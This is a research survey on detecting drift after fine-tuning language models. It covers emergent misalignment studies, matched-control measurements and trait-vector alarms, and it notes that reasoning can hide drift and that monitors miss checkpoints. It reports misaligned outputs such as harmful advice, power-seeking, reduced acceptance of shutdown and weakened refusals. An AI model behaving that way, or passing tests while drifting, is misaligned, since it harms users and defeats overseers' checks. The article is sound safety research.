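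A short trial of the planned training may be more informative than a benchmark. In this experiment, accuracy after the first 4% of fine-tuning ranked the models in roughly the right order, even though it was measured on questions within a single region.

The main results come from a tiny artificial world, but Yang and Park found a similar spread in Pythia. They took ten versions of Pythia-410M that differed only in pretraining seed and fine-tuned them on which city each invented person lived in and which country each city was in. They then asked which country each person lived in. For people whose training examples had not included that question, accuracy ranged from 0.30 to 0.54 across the versions. Each version was fine-tuned only once, so some of this spread comes from chance in fine-tuning. Nobody knows how large the effect is in commercial models.

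Two checkpoints with equal test scores can respond differently to the same further training. If a developer moves an assistant to a newly pretrained base model with the same benchmark results, what the developer learned about the effects of a fine-tuning dataset on the old model may no longer apply.

### Emergent misalignment as a test case

A good test of prediction needs a change that the training data do not openly describe. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on insecure code, and the model then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) reports that it told users to electrocute themselves, suggested violence as a way to make quick money and argued for eradicating humanity. Broad harmful behaviour after narrow training is called *emergent misalignment*.

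In the usual test, the model answers eight open-ended questions many times each. A second language model, the judge, scores each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment with human values and for coherence. An answer normally counts as misaligned if its alignment score is below 30 and it is coherent enough to judge.

The same data affect different parents very differently. Domingues and colleagues fine-tuned eight open models on 13 datasets known to cause the effect, using one procedure throughout. They tested eight behaviours, such as deception and discrimination, on subjects outside the training data. If the parent shows a behaviour at rate $r$ and the fine-tuned model at rate $r'$, the shift is

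$$\Delta=\frac{r'-r}{1-r}$$

A rise from 20% to 40%, for example, gives 0.25, because the 20-point rise is a quarter of the 80 points by which the model could still have worsened. The average shift was 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B, 0.306 for Llama-3.3-70B and 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B, with no clear relation to model size. Matched controls, trained on the same prompts with good answers, showed almost no shift.

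Some of the gap between parents may have other causes. Ministral also lost nearly seven percentage points on tests of ability, which can make answers look worse. In Qwen3.8-27B, the adapters did not change the parts that pass information between tokens in 48 of the 64 layers. Still, a developer cannot predict the drift from the dataset alone.

### Siblings trained on different harmful advice

Drift looks more regular when the copies share a parent. Haseeb and Tahir (2026), in *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, fine-tuned three copies of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, one each on harmful medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous suggestions about extreme sports. On 168 prompts outside those subjects, the copies gave misaligned answers 26.8% (medical), 34.5% (financial) and 27.3% (sports) of the time. Each dataset had only one training run, so the higher rate for finance could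 reflect the data or chance.

Haseeb and Tahir also looked for the *attention heads* responsible, which are the components of a layer that carry information from one token to another. They copied the output of one head at a time from a fine-tuned model into the parent and measured how far this pushed the parent's activations towards those typical of misaligned answers. Of the 368 heads, three ranked in the top five by this measure in all three siblings. Three random sets of five would almost never share even one head.

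They then ran each fine-tuned model on nine prompts with its top five heads replaced by the parent's. The last column of the table gives the average for random sets of five heads from the same layers.

| Harmful advice about | Misaligned answers | Top five heads replaced | Random heads replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 38.9% | 22.9% | 33.5% |
| Finance | 50.7% | 12.5% | 55.3% |
| Sports | 41.7% | 11.1% | 42.6% |

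The chosen heads clearly contribute to the behaviour, at least on these few prompts, although much of the behaviour remains in the medical model. The three common heads were also partly interchangeable. When Haseeb and Tahir moved the heads' outputs from one sibling to another, they restored 59% to 119% of the heads' original effect on how strongly the model preferred misaligned answers. A developer who has already studied one misaligned sibling would have a good first guess about which heads to examine in the next.

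### Predicting which questions go wrong

Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, also held the data fixed. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on risky financial advice using different learning-rate schedules, which set the size of the training steps at each stage. When one run learned the financial data better than another but remained safer, its safety advantage on 320 questions about harmful topics was at most 2.1 points out of 100. Among these siblings, how well a model had learned the bad advice was a good predictor of its average drift.

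On the standard eight questions, each asked in three formats, the largest advantage was 17 points. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the small number of questions. A developer who relied on that test could easily conclude, wrongly, that two siblings had diverged.

The average doesn't show which questions will go wrong, and the parent's own answers may not predict it either. In one experiment, Zhang and colleagues took a version of Qwen specialised in programming and trained it on insecure code. The parent had scored at least 97 out of 100 for harmlessness on each of the 24 prompts. After the training, the scores ranged from 74, on a question about making money quickly, to nearly 100.

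The parent's activations were more informative. Zhang and colleagues ran the parent on the text of each question and recorded its final-layer activations. They reduced these to 150 numbers, each measuring how strongly the activations pointed along one random direction. They then fitted a regression to predict the fine-tuned model's harmlessness score from those numbers. On questions left out of the fitting, it explained 22% to 52% of the variation in scores, depending on the dataset and on how they summarised the activations. In the best case, its typical error was 16.4 points, compared with 24.1 for always predicting the average.

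The regression was trained on the fine-tuned model's scores on other questions, so it could not have predicted drift before the fine-tuning. It would help a developer who has tested a drifted model on some questions decide where to test next.

The result also does not show that ancestry matters, because activations reflect what a question is about, and answers on some topics may go wrong more often in any model. Zhang and colleagues did not test this by fitting the same regression to the activations of an unrelated model. Activations from the original pretrained model, before it became an assistant, worked about as well as those from the immediate parent.

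Zhang and colleagues also examined the mechanism more directly by comparing the parent's activations on test questions with its activations on the training prompts. The more the two overlapped, the more similar the directions in which fine-tuning shifted them. At a middle layer, the overlap explained 84% of the variation in how well shifts on the training prompts accounted for shifts on the test questions, compared with only 26% at the final layer. These figures concern shifts in activations, and similar shifts need not produce equally harmful answers.

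### How robust is the effect?

In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on risky financial advice, then sound advice, then risky advice again. The first stage produced emergent misalignment. Just 40 examples of sound advice then seemed to remove it, and the second round of risky advice hardly brought it back.

The researchers then noticed that the sound answers were much longer than the risky ones. After they made the lengths similar, the second round of risky advice misaligned the model again, so its apparent immunity had depended on this accidental difference. A difference in length could also confound a matched control, because a sibling trained on good, longer answers would differ from the suspect model in both the quality and the length of its training data.

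Earlier work had reported that an adapter's weights turn sharply in a new direction as misalignment appears, and Rao and colleagues checked whether this turn works as a warning sign. They saw one around step 200 of the first stage, but the model's answers did not change at the same time. In later stages, the signal rose and fell several times, whether the model was getting better or worse. On this evidence, a developer should not use it to predict drift.

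They conclude that the evidence for emergent misalignment is weaker than earlier papers suggest. But they reproduced the original effect, so their experiment mainly undermines the idea of a quick and lasting cure. The effect is also hard to dismiss as a side effect of fine-tuning in general, because Domingues and colleagues found near-zero shifts in their matched controls.

### Does the family tree predict performance?

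Developers have published thousands of open models along with records of each one's parents. Some models are fine-tuned from a single parent, and others are *merges*, which combine the weights of several. In *Can a Crow Hatch a Falcon?*, Tamura, Yano and colleagues (2025) used these records to predict scores on six public benchmarks.

Their method gives every model $u$ a short list of numbers $m_u$ and every question $i$ a list $x_i$. The predicted chance that the model answers correctly is $\sigma(m_u\cdot x_i)$, where $\sigma$ is a function that turns any number into one between 0 and 1. A computer adjusts the lists to fit known results while keeping this penalty small:

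$$\frac12\sum_{u,v}A_{uv}\lVert m_u-m_v\rVert^2$$

Here $A_{uv}$ is 1 if one of the two models comes directly from the other, and 0 otherwise. The penalty makes each parent's list more similar to its child's, so the prediction for a model with few known results relies more on its relatives.

Tamura and colleagues tested the method on 143 relatives of Qwen 2.5-7B, keeping 18 for the final test. The correlation between predicted and actual overall performance was 0.719, compared with 0.367 for averaging the results of a model's close relatives and 0.460 for a neural network without information about parents. These figures are imprecise with only 18 models, and the 95% interval around 0.719 runs from about 0.38 to 0.89.

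In a repeat of the test on 2,934 models from many families, simple averaging did better, with a correlation of 0.523, close to the full method's 0.579. This is probably because a model's family is a good predictor of its performance when some families are much stronger than others. That advantage disappears when comparing models within one family, as diagnosing drift requires.

It is also unclear how much the family tree contributed to the best result. The main comparison did not include the same method without the penalty. In a separate check, the method's accuracy on individual questions hardly changed when the researchers made the penalty a million times weaker. They take this as a sign that family information is robust, but it may mean that the penalty did little and most of the success came from patterns in the known results.

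### Average behaviour, single answers and rare faults

A model's relatives predict its overall score much better than its answers to single questions. Given one question that a model answered correctly and one that a model got wrong, Tamura and colleagues' method assigned the higher chance of success to the correctly answered question about 62% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. The same method can still predict overall scores well because its errors on single questions can cancel out.

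Models with the same average rate of misalignment can also misbehave in different ways. Domingues and colleagues found 1,317 pairs of fine-tuned models with identical rates on the standard eight questions. In 68% of these pairs, at least one of the eight behaviours differed by more than 0.20 on their scale, most often deception. Models trained on insecure code had an average rate of zero on the standard questions, but their discrimination score had shifted by 0.18. When a developer uses a sibling to predict how a new model will drift, matching overall rates don't guarantee that the two will fail in the same way.

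Faults that appear in only a few training runs are harder still to predict from relatives. Yang and Park fine-tuned models that had never seen the two regions connected, and none of 30 runs passed the mixed test. That result is compatible with a true success rate of nearly 10%. Likewise, if a developer trains 30 siblings and finds a particular fault in none of them, the fault could still occur in nearly 10% of training runs. With five siblings, it could occur in up to 45%.

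## Behavioural experiments: measuring drift against a matched copy

A developer who suspects drift usually has one changed model, one or two relatives and a list of test questions, and rarely has 30 siblings to compare. The developer then has to distinguish real differences between the models' answers from noise. In October 2026 Kaplan studied how to do this, using copies in which he had caused measured amounts of drift.

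He started from two open models, Qwen3.5-9B, which can write out its reasoning before answering, and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, which answers directly. He fine-tuned copies of both on the same 6,000 medical questions. One copy of each, the matched control, was trained only on correct answers. The others were trained on sets in which some or all of the answers were subtly harmful. All copies of a model had the same questions and the same amount of training, and differed only in how many of the training answers were harmful.

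Most of the test questions were unrelated to medicine. Thirty concerned self-interest, such as whether the model would turn down resources or access that its task didn't need. Another thirty concerned whether it would let its operator stop or modify it. Kaplan worded each of these in six ways. He added 35 clearly harmful requests from HarmBench, a public benchmark, which a well-behaved model should refuse. Each model answered every prompt twice, and a separate language model classified the answers as aligned or not. Drift here means the change in the percentage of aligned answers, normally measured against the control.

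Kaplan chose the first two subjects after a preliminary run that covered seven. In that run, the fully harmful copy's overall score fell by only 2.6 percentage points, which was within the noise, while its self-interest score fell by about 18, so a single overall score would have missed the drift. He then wrote new self-interest questions for the main study, and the score fell by 12 points. Estimates often shrink like this when a researcher picks a measure because it moved a lot the first time.

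### The smallest drift a test can detect

Every model answered everything twice, so Kaplan could run his null test on each. The classifier is equally prone to mistakes in both samples, so on average they cancel. On self-interest, two samples from the same model typically differed by about 3 points. The 95% interval excluded zero in 2 of 40 cases, the number expected by chance.

A month earlier, Kaplan (2026) had used a similar approach in *A Calibrated Instrument for Measuring How Inference Optimizations Affect Output Quality* to test cheaper ways of running a model. The study also used speculative decoding as a null test for the serving software. In speculative decoding, a small model drafts several tokens, and the full model accepts or replaces them under a rule that leaves the output probabilities unchanged, apart from rounding. Any real loss of quality must therefore come from a fault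 in the set-up, and the test exposed two such faults during development. A developer who has moved a model to new serving software could run this kind of test before blaming the weights.

In the drift study, Kaplan compared models question by question. This removes some of the noise, because a question that both models answer equally badly adds nothing to the difference between them. To estimate the remaining noise, he drew 30 questions at random from the 30, allowing repeats, and recalculated the drift. He did this 10,000 times. The standard deviation of the results is the *standard error* (SE). He always drew a question with all its wordings, because they tend to go wrong together. In the worst case, this clustering tripled the variance, so 180 prompts gave about as much information as 60 unrelated ones would have.

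The *minimum detectable drift* is the smallest true drift that the test would detect 80% of the time:

$$\text{minimum detectable drift}=(1.96+0.84)\times\text{SE}=2.8\times\text{SE}$$

A measured difference counts as detected at the usual 5% level if it exceeds 1.96 standard errors. If the true drift were exactly that large, the measurement would fall below this threshold half the time by chance. If the true drift were 0.84 standard errors larger, the measurement would exceed the threshold 80% of the time.

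For Qwen with reasoning on, the minimum was about 3.2 points on self-interest. With reasoning off, the answers varied more and the minimum rose to about 8 points. On harmful requests, with only 35 questions and no rewordings, the minimum was 14.7 points even with reasoning on.

The standard error shrinks with the square root of the number of questions, so halving the minimum takes four times as many questions. Lowering it from 3.2 points to 1.6 would take 120 self-interest questions instead of 30, which makes 720 prompts at six wordings per question. For harmful requests, lowering it from 14.7 points to 7.35 would take 140 questions instead of 35.

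A better classifier would help much less. When the classifier labelled 600 answers a second time, 98.5% of the labels stayed the same. Its inconsistency accounted for only 2% to 16% of the variability in a comparison, and most of the rest came from randomness in the models' answers.

Detecting changes in rare behaviours takes far more data. Kaplan calculates that reliably detecting a rise in a behaviour's rate from 0.4% to 0.9% would take about 4,000 independent answers from each model. Asking the standard eight questions on emergent misalignment 500 times each would produce 4,000 answers, but they would not count as independent because only the eight questions are independent of one another.

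### Dividing a fall in refusals

With reasoning on, the three main versions of Qwen refused harmful requests at these rates:

| Version of Qwen | Harmful requests refused |
|---|---|
| Unmodified | 87.1% |
| Control, correct advice only | 78.6% |
| Harmful advice only | 62.3% |

A developer who compared only the unmodified model and the harmful copy would see a fall of 24.8 points and might blame all of it on the harmful advice. The control divides it into two parts:

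$$87.1-62.3=(87.1-78.6)+(78.6-62.3)=8.5+16.3$$

The estimated effect of fine-tuning on medical advice at all is 8.5 points, and the estimated effect of making that advice harmful is 16.3 points.

A similar comparison had a minimum detectable effect of 14.7 points, which gives a standard error of about 5.3 points when divided by 2.8. By that estimate, a difference has to exceed roughly 10.3 points to stand out from the noise. Only the 16.3-point difference does. The 8.5-point difference amounts to just six answers, with 35 requests each asked twice.

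Even so, part of the 8.5-point fall is probably real. With reasoning off, the same control's refusal rate on harmful requests was 31 points lower than the unmodified model's, and Llama's control was 19 points lower than the unmodified Llama. Kaplan did not plan these comparisons in advance, but they agree with earlier evidence that harmless fine-tuning can weaken refusals. Detecting an 8.5-point fall four times out of five would take about 105 requests, since $35\times(14.7/8.5)^2\approx105$.

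When a test finds no drift, Kaplan also reports how much drift could still be present. On self-interest with reasoning on, the 75% harmful copy of Qwen scored 1.2 points below its control, and the 90% interval lay within 2.9 points of zero. Llama's control scored 2.2 points below the unmodified Llama, but the interval extended to 8.6 points from zero. Both results count as "no drift detected", but only the Qwen result rules out a drift of 5 points.

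### Drift that disappears when the model reasons

The 2.9-point bound holds only when Qwen reasons before answering. With reasoning switched off, the same weights gave a very different result. The table shows self-interest drift in percentage points, relative to each model's control. The last column shows the shift in Qwen's activations as a percentage of the shift in the fully harmful copy.

| Harmful share of training answers | Qwen, reasoning on | Qwen, reasoning off | Llama | Qwen's internal power-seeking reading |
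|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.0 | −4.7 | not trained | 20% |
| 50% | −0.9 | −15.0 | not trained | 49% |
| 75% | −1.2 | −30.4 | −18.6 | 71% |
| 90% | −8.7 | −36.1 | −26.5 | 94% |
| 100% | −12.1 | −42.9 | −30.6 | 100% |

When 75% of the training data was harmful, the drift was about 1 point with reasoning on and 30 points with it off. Medical answers showed the same pattern. On questions outside the training data, this copy gave harmful advice 2% of the time with reasoning on and 42% with it off.

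A little reasoning hid most of the drift. In a separate run, Kaplan let the 75% copy reason for at most 256 tokens, usually cutting it off before it had finished, and the drift fell from 21 points to 5. Kaplan also replaced the reasoning with 256 tokens of filler, either repeated dots or one repeated sentence. The drift was then about 15 points, compared with 23 with no reasoning and 5 with the model's own reasoning. Whether the filler had any effect is less certain, because only one of the four comparisons between filler and no reasoning had an interval that excluded zero.

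Kaplan's classifier found misaligned reasoning followed by an aligned answer in under 2% of replies, so this pattern does not seem to explain the effect of reasoning. He suggests that the training mainly changed how the model answers when it doesn't reason first, because the medical examples contained no reasoning. Fine-tuning on the same answers with reasoning included would test this, but he has not done so. Reasoning may also bring back behaviour from the original safety training. Part of the effect arises because reasoning pushed every copy, including the control, towards 100% aligned, which leaves less room for differences to show, but this cannot account for a gap of 30 points.

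The 1-point figure may be slightly too low, because when a model used up its 8,000 tokens without answering, Kaplan discarded the attempt and asked again. When he instead cut the reasoning off at 4,096 tokens and made the model answer, a drift of about 4 points remained in the 75% copy.

The reasoning setting is part of the serving set-up, and operators sometimes change it, as Anthropic did with Claude Code. A developer who tests a new checkpoint only with full reasoning could approve it and then expose the drift by reducing reasoning to save tokens.

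Kaplan also tried putting harmful examples in the context instead of the training data. Before each question, he showed the unmodified Qwen 100 exchanges in which it appeared to have given bad medical advice. Its self-interest did not measurably change, and none of its answers to 194 medical questions were harmful. It left another 46 unanswered because it ran out of tokens while reasoning. However, he ran this test only with reasoning on, the setting that also hid drift in the weights.

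### Reading traits from activations

The last column of the table comes from a method that does not look at answers. Runjin Chen and colleagues introduced *persona vectors* in 2025, and Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, describe how to make one. The researcher prompts a model to show a trait, such as malice, and prompts it separately to show the opposite. A judge model scores the answers, and the researcher discards any that are incoherent or fail to show what the prompt asked for. At one chosen layer, the researcher averages the activations over the answers that remain in each group and subtracts:

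$$v=\bar h^{+}-\bar h^{-}$$

Here $\bar h^{+}$ is the average for answers that show the trait and $\bar h^{-}$ the average for the opposite answers. To compare a changed model with a reference copy, the researcher runs both on the same neutral prompts and measures how far the average activation has moved along $v$:

$$\text{reading}=\frac{(\bar h_{\text{new}}-\bar h_{\text{old}})\cdot v}{\lVert v\rVert}$$

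Suppose a layer had only two activations and $v=(3,4)$. A shift of $(1,2)$ gives a reading of $(3+8)/5=2.2$. A shift of $(4,-3)$ is more than twice as large but gives a reading of zero, because it is perpendicular to $v$. Changes perpendicular to the trait direction $v$ don't affect the reading, but any change partly along $v$ does, whatever its cause.

The method assumes that a direction found in one checkpoint keeps its meaning in a relative, and the evidence for this is fairly good. Moskvoretskii and colleagues extracted trait vectors from OLMo-3-7B after only 0.22% of its pretraining, and adding them to the finished assistant's activations still strengthened those traits. But the early vectors had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 with those from the end of pretraining, so a developer who wants precise readings would do better to extract the vectors from a close relative.

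A related model is also sometimes the only source of a vector. In *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist*, Zeng, Emami and Choi (2026) could not make an "evil" vector from gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, because it refused to write the evil examples. They took a vector from a fine-tuned version of the model instead, and it worked when they transferred it to the original.

In *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*, Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026) combined seven traits: honesty, helpfulness, harmlessness, power-seeking, corrigibility (willingness to accept correction), sycophancy and confidence. For each trait, they wrote five system prompts that encouraged it and five that discouraged it, and paired every prompt with 30 questions. They recorded activations at the last token before the model's answer, so the model did not have to write anything.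 They then used 115 neutral prompts to measure how far each checkpoint had moved along the seven trait directions.

To judge from seven readings whether a checkpoint is dangerous, Nghiem and colleagues fine-tuned each of four models on four datasets, measured how often the resulting checkpoints gave misaligned answers, and trained a predictor to estimate that rate from the readings. They thus used siblings of the suspect model to calibrate the predictor. They then tested it on 468 checkpoints from three other datasets, counting a checkpoint as dangerous if it gave misaligned answers more than 6% of the time.

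The alarm missed 4 of the 217 dangerous checkpoints and went off for 5 of the 251 safe ones. An alarm based on a single "evil" persona vector missed 8 and gave 64 false alarms. But the result depends a good deal on the predictor. The best was a random forest, which averages many decision trees. A linear predictor with the same seven readings missed 36 and gave 53 false alarms.

The alarm usually gave no advance warning. In 24 training runs that became misaligned, it went off at the same checkpoint as the change in behaviour 16 times, earlier four times and later four times. It would mainly be useful for deciding which checkpoints to put through expensive testing. It also needs recalibrating for a new model. An alarm calibrated on the smaller models missed every dangerous checkpoint of a 14-billion-parameter Qwen, and recalibrating on that model cut the miss rate to 16.4%. Calibration from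 a clean parent failed when the starting model was already misaligned, which is a serious weakness if the developer isn't sure the parent is sound.

Kaplan ran Nghiem and colleagues' published code on his own copies, with reasoning switched off. At a 75% harmful share, Qwen's power-seeking reading and its self-interest drift with reasoning off had each reached 71% of their full shift. The readings therefore showed drift that was hidden in the answers Qwen gave after reasoning.

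A developer without a matched control would misinterpret the same readings. In Qwen, fine-tuning on correct advice shifted the power-seeking reading about twice as much as changing the advice from correct to harmful did, yet the control trained on correct advice did not become more self-interested. Two copies trained on the same data with different random seeds also differed by up to about 20% of the full shift on some traits, while changing the test prompts moved the readings by only 1% to 3%.

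Kaplan looked at the traits one at a time, but their combined pattern may better separate harmless from harmful training. Nghiem and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning siblings on the same extreme sports prompts with either dangerous or harmless answers. In Llama, the harmless copies moved 72% as far as the dangerous ones across the seven traits, but their predicted rate of misalignment was only 21% as high. In Qwen, the figures were 65% and 39%. Across all four models, the alarm missed 6.2% of dangerous checkpoints and falsely flagged 0.9% of safe ones.

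Kaplan's results come from two small models, two training topics, one set of fine-tuning settings and, for most doses, a single training run. He ran the reasoning-on copies on different servers, where an unchanged model's readings varied by up to 3 points. Two judge models gave his questions an average of 6 out of 7 for how likely they were to be tests. The self-interest questions that looked most like tests showed no more or less drift than the others, but a model that deliberately behaved well in tests could still have passed. He did not test updates to commercial models, and nobody knows whether reasoning hides drift as well in larger models. His questions covered only three of the eight kinds of behaviour on his original list, and a fixed set of questions cannot reveal a change that none of them touch.

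### Asking a language model what changed

A developer who doesn't know what to look for can collect two models' answers to ordinary prompts and have a language model propose the differences. *Simple LLM Baselines Are Competitive for Model Diffing* (Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues, 2026) compared two ways of doing this on answers to 1,000 prompts from real chatbot conversations.

In their language-model method, Gemini 2.5 Flash reads each pair of answers and lists the differences. A program groups similar differences, and Gemini summarises each group as a hypothesis, such as "model A gives shorter answers". The researchers drop any group in which fewer than 65% of the differences point to the same model.

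*Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (Jiang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) describes the alternative. A third model, Llama 3.3 70B, processes all the answers, and a *sparse autoencoder* represents Llama's activations as a few active items from a large learned dictionary. Each item has a label, such as "mentions of dogs". The method selects items active more often for one model's answers than for the other's, and a language model uses them to write hypotheses about how the answers differ.

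Kempf and colleagues tested the hypotheses on 500 new prompts. For each pair of answers, a judge model decided whether the behaviour was stronger in one answer, and in which, without knowing what the hypothesis predicted. If the judge picks the predicted model $n_+$ times and the other model $n_-$ times out of $n$, then

$$\text{frequency}=\frac{n_++n_-}{n},\qquad \text{accuracy}=\frac{n_+}{n_++n_-}$$

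Earlier work combined the two measures in a single score, which in this notation is $(n_+-n_-)/n$. A behaviour that appears in 10% of pairs, always in the predicted model, scores 0.1, and so does one that appears in every pair but in the predicted model only 55% of the time. The first could be a rare and serious fault and the second a slight change of tone, so it makes sense to keep the measures separate.

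The comparison also used three other measures. Language models rated each hypothesis from 1 to 5 on how interesting and how abstract it was. The third measure, the *acceptance rate*, is the share of hypotheses that the judge confirmed on the same data used to generate them.

Two of the three tests used *model organisms*, models that researchers train to have a known trait so they can test detection methods. One was a Qwen model fine-tuned on risky financial advice. Both methods detected that it gave harmful advice. The language-model method's hypothesis about unethical or dangerous advice had an accuracy of 100% but a frequency of only 3.4% (17 of the 500 prompts). With so few cases, the true accuracy could be as low as about 84%.

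The language-model method also found that this model's answers were much shorter than the parent's, averaging 68 tokens compared with 496. But the parent is not a matched control, so the drop in length may come from the form of the training answers and have little to do with their harmfulness. Comparing the model with a sibling trained on sound advice of the same length would settle this.

Another test compared two releases of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a commercial Google model. Both methods found that the newer release used more tables. A direct count confirmed this, finding tables in 13.9% of the newer release's answers and 0.7% of the older one's. The language-model method described the change as presenting organised information, while the sparse-autoencoder method identified the characters used to draw tables. Hypotheses were less reliable here than for the model organisms. Their average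 accuracy was 63.4% for the language-model method and 72.3% for the sparse-autoencoder method, compared with over 87% for both methods in the other tests.

Across the three tests, the methods were similar in accuracy, frequency and interest. The language-model method gave more abstract descriptions and usually had a higher acceptance rate. Jiang and colleagues had reported better results for sparse autoencoders, which found bigger differences than their language-model baselines at between one-eighth and half of the cost. The two results are compatible, because Kempf and colleagues used an improved language-model method and did not measure cost. For a developer comparing two checkpoints once, the language-model method looks like the better place to start, since its hypotheses are easier to act on. The sparse autoencoder becomes more attractive with many versions, because it processes each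 version's answers only once.

Kempf and colleagues also looked for the points in a text where the two Gemini versions' next-token predictions differed most. They sampled 20 short continuations from each model at those points, but mostly found differences in formatting. The size of a difference in token predictions is generally a poor guide to its importance. When Kaplan reduced the precision of a Qwen model's weights from 16 bits to 3, its token choices changed more in English prose than on hard maths and programming problems. But quality fell by only 0.46 points on a seven-point scale in prose, compared with 1.11 on the hard problems, where one wrong digit can spoil an answer.

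Open-ended methods also need a null test, because a language model asked for differences may invent some. *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models* (Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues, 2026) presents a similar method that tests each hypothesis statistically. The paper applies it to models changed by editing a fact, removing knowledge or training on another model's reasoning, and reports that the method did not find differences where there were none.

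Missing a real difference is harder to guard against. The other model organism that Kempf and colleagues tested was a Gemma model trained to assume, without saying so, that the user is a woman. Both methods missed this and detected only side effects of the training, such as shorter and more repetitive answers. The researchers then judged that only 57 of the 1,000 prompts were likely to reveal the assumption. They sampled 200 answers to each of these from both the fine-tuned model and its parent. Fewer than 7% of the answers from either model assumed a female user, with no significant difference between the two. Questions such as what to wear to a wedding did reveal the assumption, but a developer would have to suspect it already to know to ask them.

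## Controlled tests of reading a change from outputs, activations and weights

A fine-tune can change a model while leaving nearly all of its answers the same. If the probability of "cake" in the middle of a news story rises from one in a million to one in ten thousand, hardly any story will contain the word, and a comparison of written answers like Kempf and colleagues' will probably miss the change. But the logits, activations and weights will all have changed. A developer who has both checkpoints can compare all three directly, using ordinary text and without first guessing what changed. The simplest methods don't require training another network, whereas crosscoders do.

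### Counting the tokens that rise

Kocher, West and colleagues (2026), in *Diff Mining*, compare the logits. They run the old and new models on the same text and calculate, for each token $v$ that could follow a passage $x$, how far its logit has moved:

$$\Delta^v(x)=\ell^v_{\text{new}}(x)-\ell^v_{\text{old}}(x)$$

By default they use the first 30 positions of 1,000 web texts, which gives 30,000 contexts. For each context they list the 100 tokens whose logits rose most. They then rank the tokens by the number of lists each one appears on.

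A token can become more likely in one context for many reasons, but if it becomes more likely after thousands of unrelated passages, the fine-tune is probably raising its probability everywhere. Kocher and colleagues tried the method on a model that had acquired a preference for cats through subliminal learning, from number sequences alone. The token "cats" appeared on 11.7% of the lists, compared with about 0.1% expected for a token chosen at random from a vocabulary of 100,000.

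A single ranking mixes everything the model learned, so a second version of the method groups tokens that tend to rise in the same contexts. Kocher and colleagues applied it to a model trained on false facts about cake baking and comments in computer code. One group contained baking words in English and Chinese, and another contained mostly coding words. A third was almost all fragments in capital letters, which came from the headings of the training documents and were unrelated to either topic.

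### Exaggerating the difference between two checkpoints

Diff Mining produces words, but a developer may want to see the behaviour itself. Goodfire's *Discovering Undesired Rare Behaviors via Model Diff Amplification*, which Santiago Aranguri and Thomas McGrath wrote in 2025, describes how to make a rare behaviour common enough to observe. At every step the program computes both models' logits, exaggerates the difference, and draws the next token from the result:

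$$z_{\text{amplified}}=z_{\text{new}}+\alpha\,(z_{\text{new}}-z_{\text{old}})$$

Before rescaling, each token's probability is then $p_{\text{new}}\,(p_{\text{new}}/p_{\text{old}})^{\alpha}$. If fine-tuning raised a token's probability from 0.01% to 0.1%, setting $\alpha=1$ applies the same tenfold increase again, to about 1%. These factors multiply across the many tokens in an answer, so even a small $\alpha$ can have a large effect.

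Goodfire fine-tuned a small Llama model on medical advice, 5% of which was bad, then asked it what to do about an annoying husband. About 1 answer in 10,000 was harmful. With $\alpha=0.3$, the rate was 1 in 30. The judge's definition of harm was broad, though. A random selection of the answers judged harmful included advice to get a gun, but also advice to build a friendship with the husband before leaving.

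The method can also give early warning during training. Before a round of reinforcement learning, a small OLMo model refused to make a nasty remark about a birthday party in all 50,000 attempts. The finished model complied 1 time in 100. After 5% of the training, the model still refused every time, but the amplified version complied 1 time in 25. The right value of $\alpha$ depends on how far apart the two checkpoints' logits are. Goodfire used $\alpha=20$ here because the checkpoints had barely separated, but too large a value makes the text incoherent.

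In that example, the amplified rate was four times the finished model's actual rate. Goodfire therefore warns that amplification helps find behaviours but doesn't measure how common they are. Anthropic has since applied the technique to Claude.

Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026), in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, found a way to work back to the true rate. They studied fine-tuning that made insecure code rarer, so they pushed the logits in the opposite direction, past the parent, until failures became common. On their scale the parent is at $\alpha=0$ and the fine-tuned model at $\alpha=-1$. Over part of the range, the logarithm of the failure rate $P$ rises in nearly a straight line, which gives

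$$P(\beta)\approx P(\alpha)\,e^{-(\alpha-\beta)s}$$

Here $s$ is the slope of the line. They estimate it from one batch of answers by averaging how fast each failing answer's log-probability rises with $\alpha$. If 10% of answers fail at $\alpha=4$ and the slope is 2, the estimated failure rate is $0.1\times e^{-8}$, or about 1 in 30,000, for the parent and about 1 in 220,000 for the fine-tuned model.

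They tested 41 such estimates against direct counts, labelling 1,024 answers per batch. Of these, 37 were within a factor of three, for rates as low as a few in 100,000. Of the four misses, one was about eight times too low and another about five times too high. The evidence covers only short pieces of code from one 8-billion-parameter model, and the method required a program that could recognise the failure. A developer would therefore use amplification first to find out what to count, then this method to estimate how often it happens.

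### Decoding the average activation difference

In October 2025, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, introduced a method based on activations, the *Activation Difference Lens* (ADL). They run both models on $N=10{,}000$ web texts and record the activations $h_j$ at each of the first five tokens, in the middle layer. For each position $j$ they average the difference:

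$$\bar\delta_j=\frac1N\sum_{n=1}^{N}\big(h^{\text{new}}_j(x_n)-h^{\text{old}}_j(x_n)\big)$$

The texts are unrelated to the fine-tuning, so averaging removes most of what is particular to each one and leaves a shift that the fine-tuned model makes regardless of the text.

Two decoding methods turn this shift into words. The *logit lens* computes logits from the shift as if it were the network's final activation. *Patchscope* scales the shift, inserts it into the model's activations on a prompt that repeats each of several words in turn, and records which word the model predicts next. The shift can also be used as a steering vector while the model writes. When a model fine-tuned on risky financial advice was steered this way and asked for a joke about a barista, its response began "Triple the risk to make returns?"

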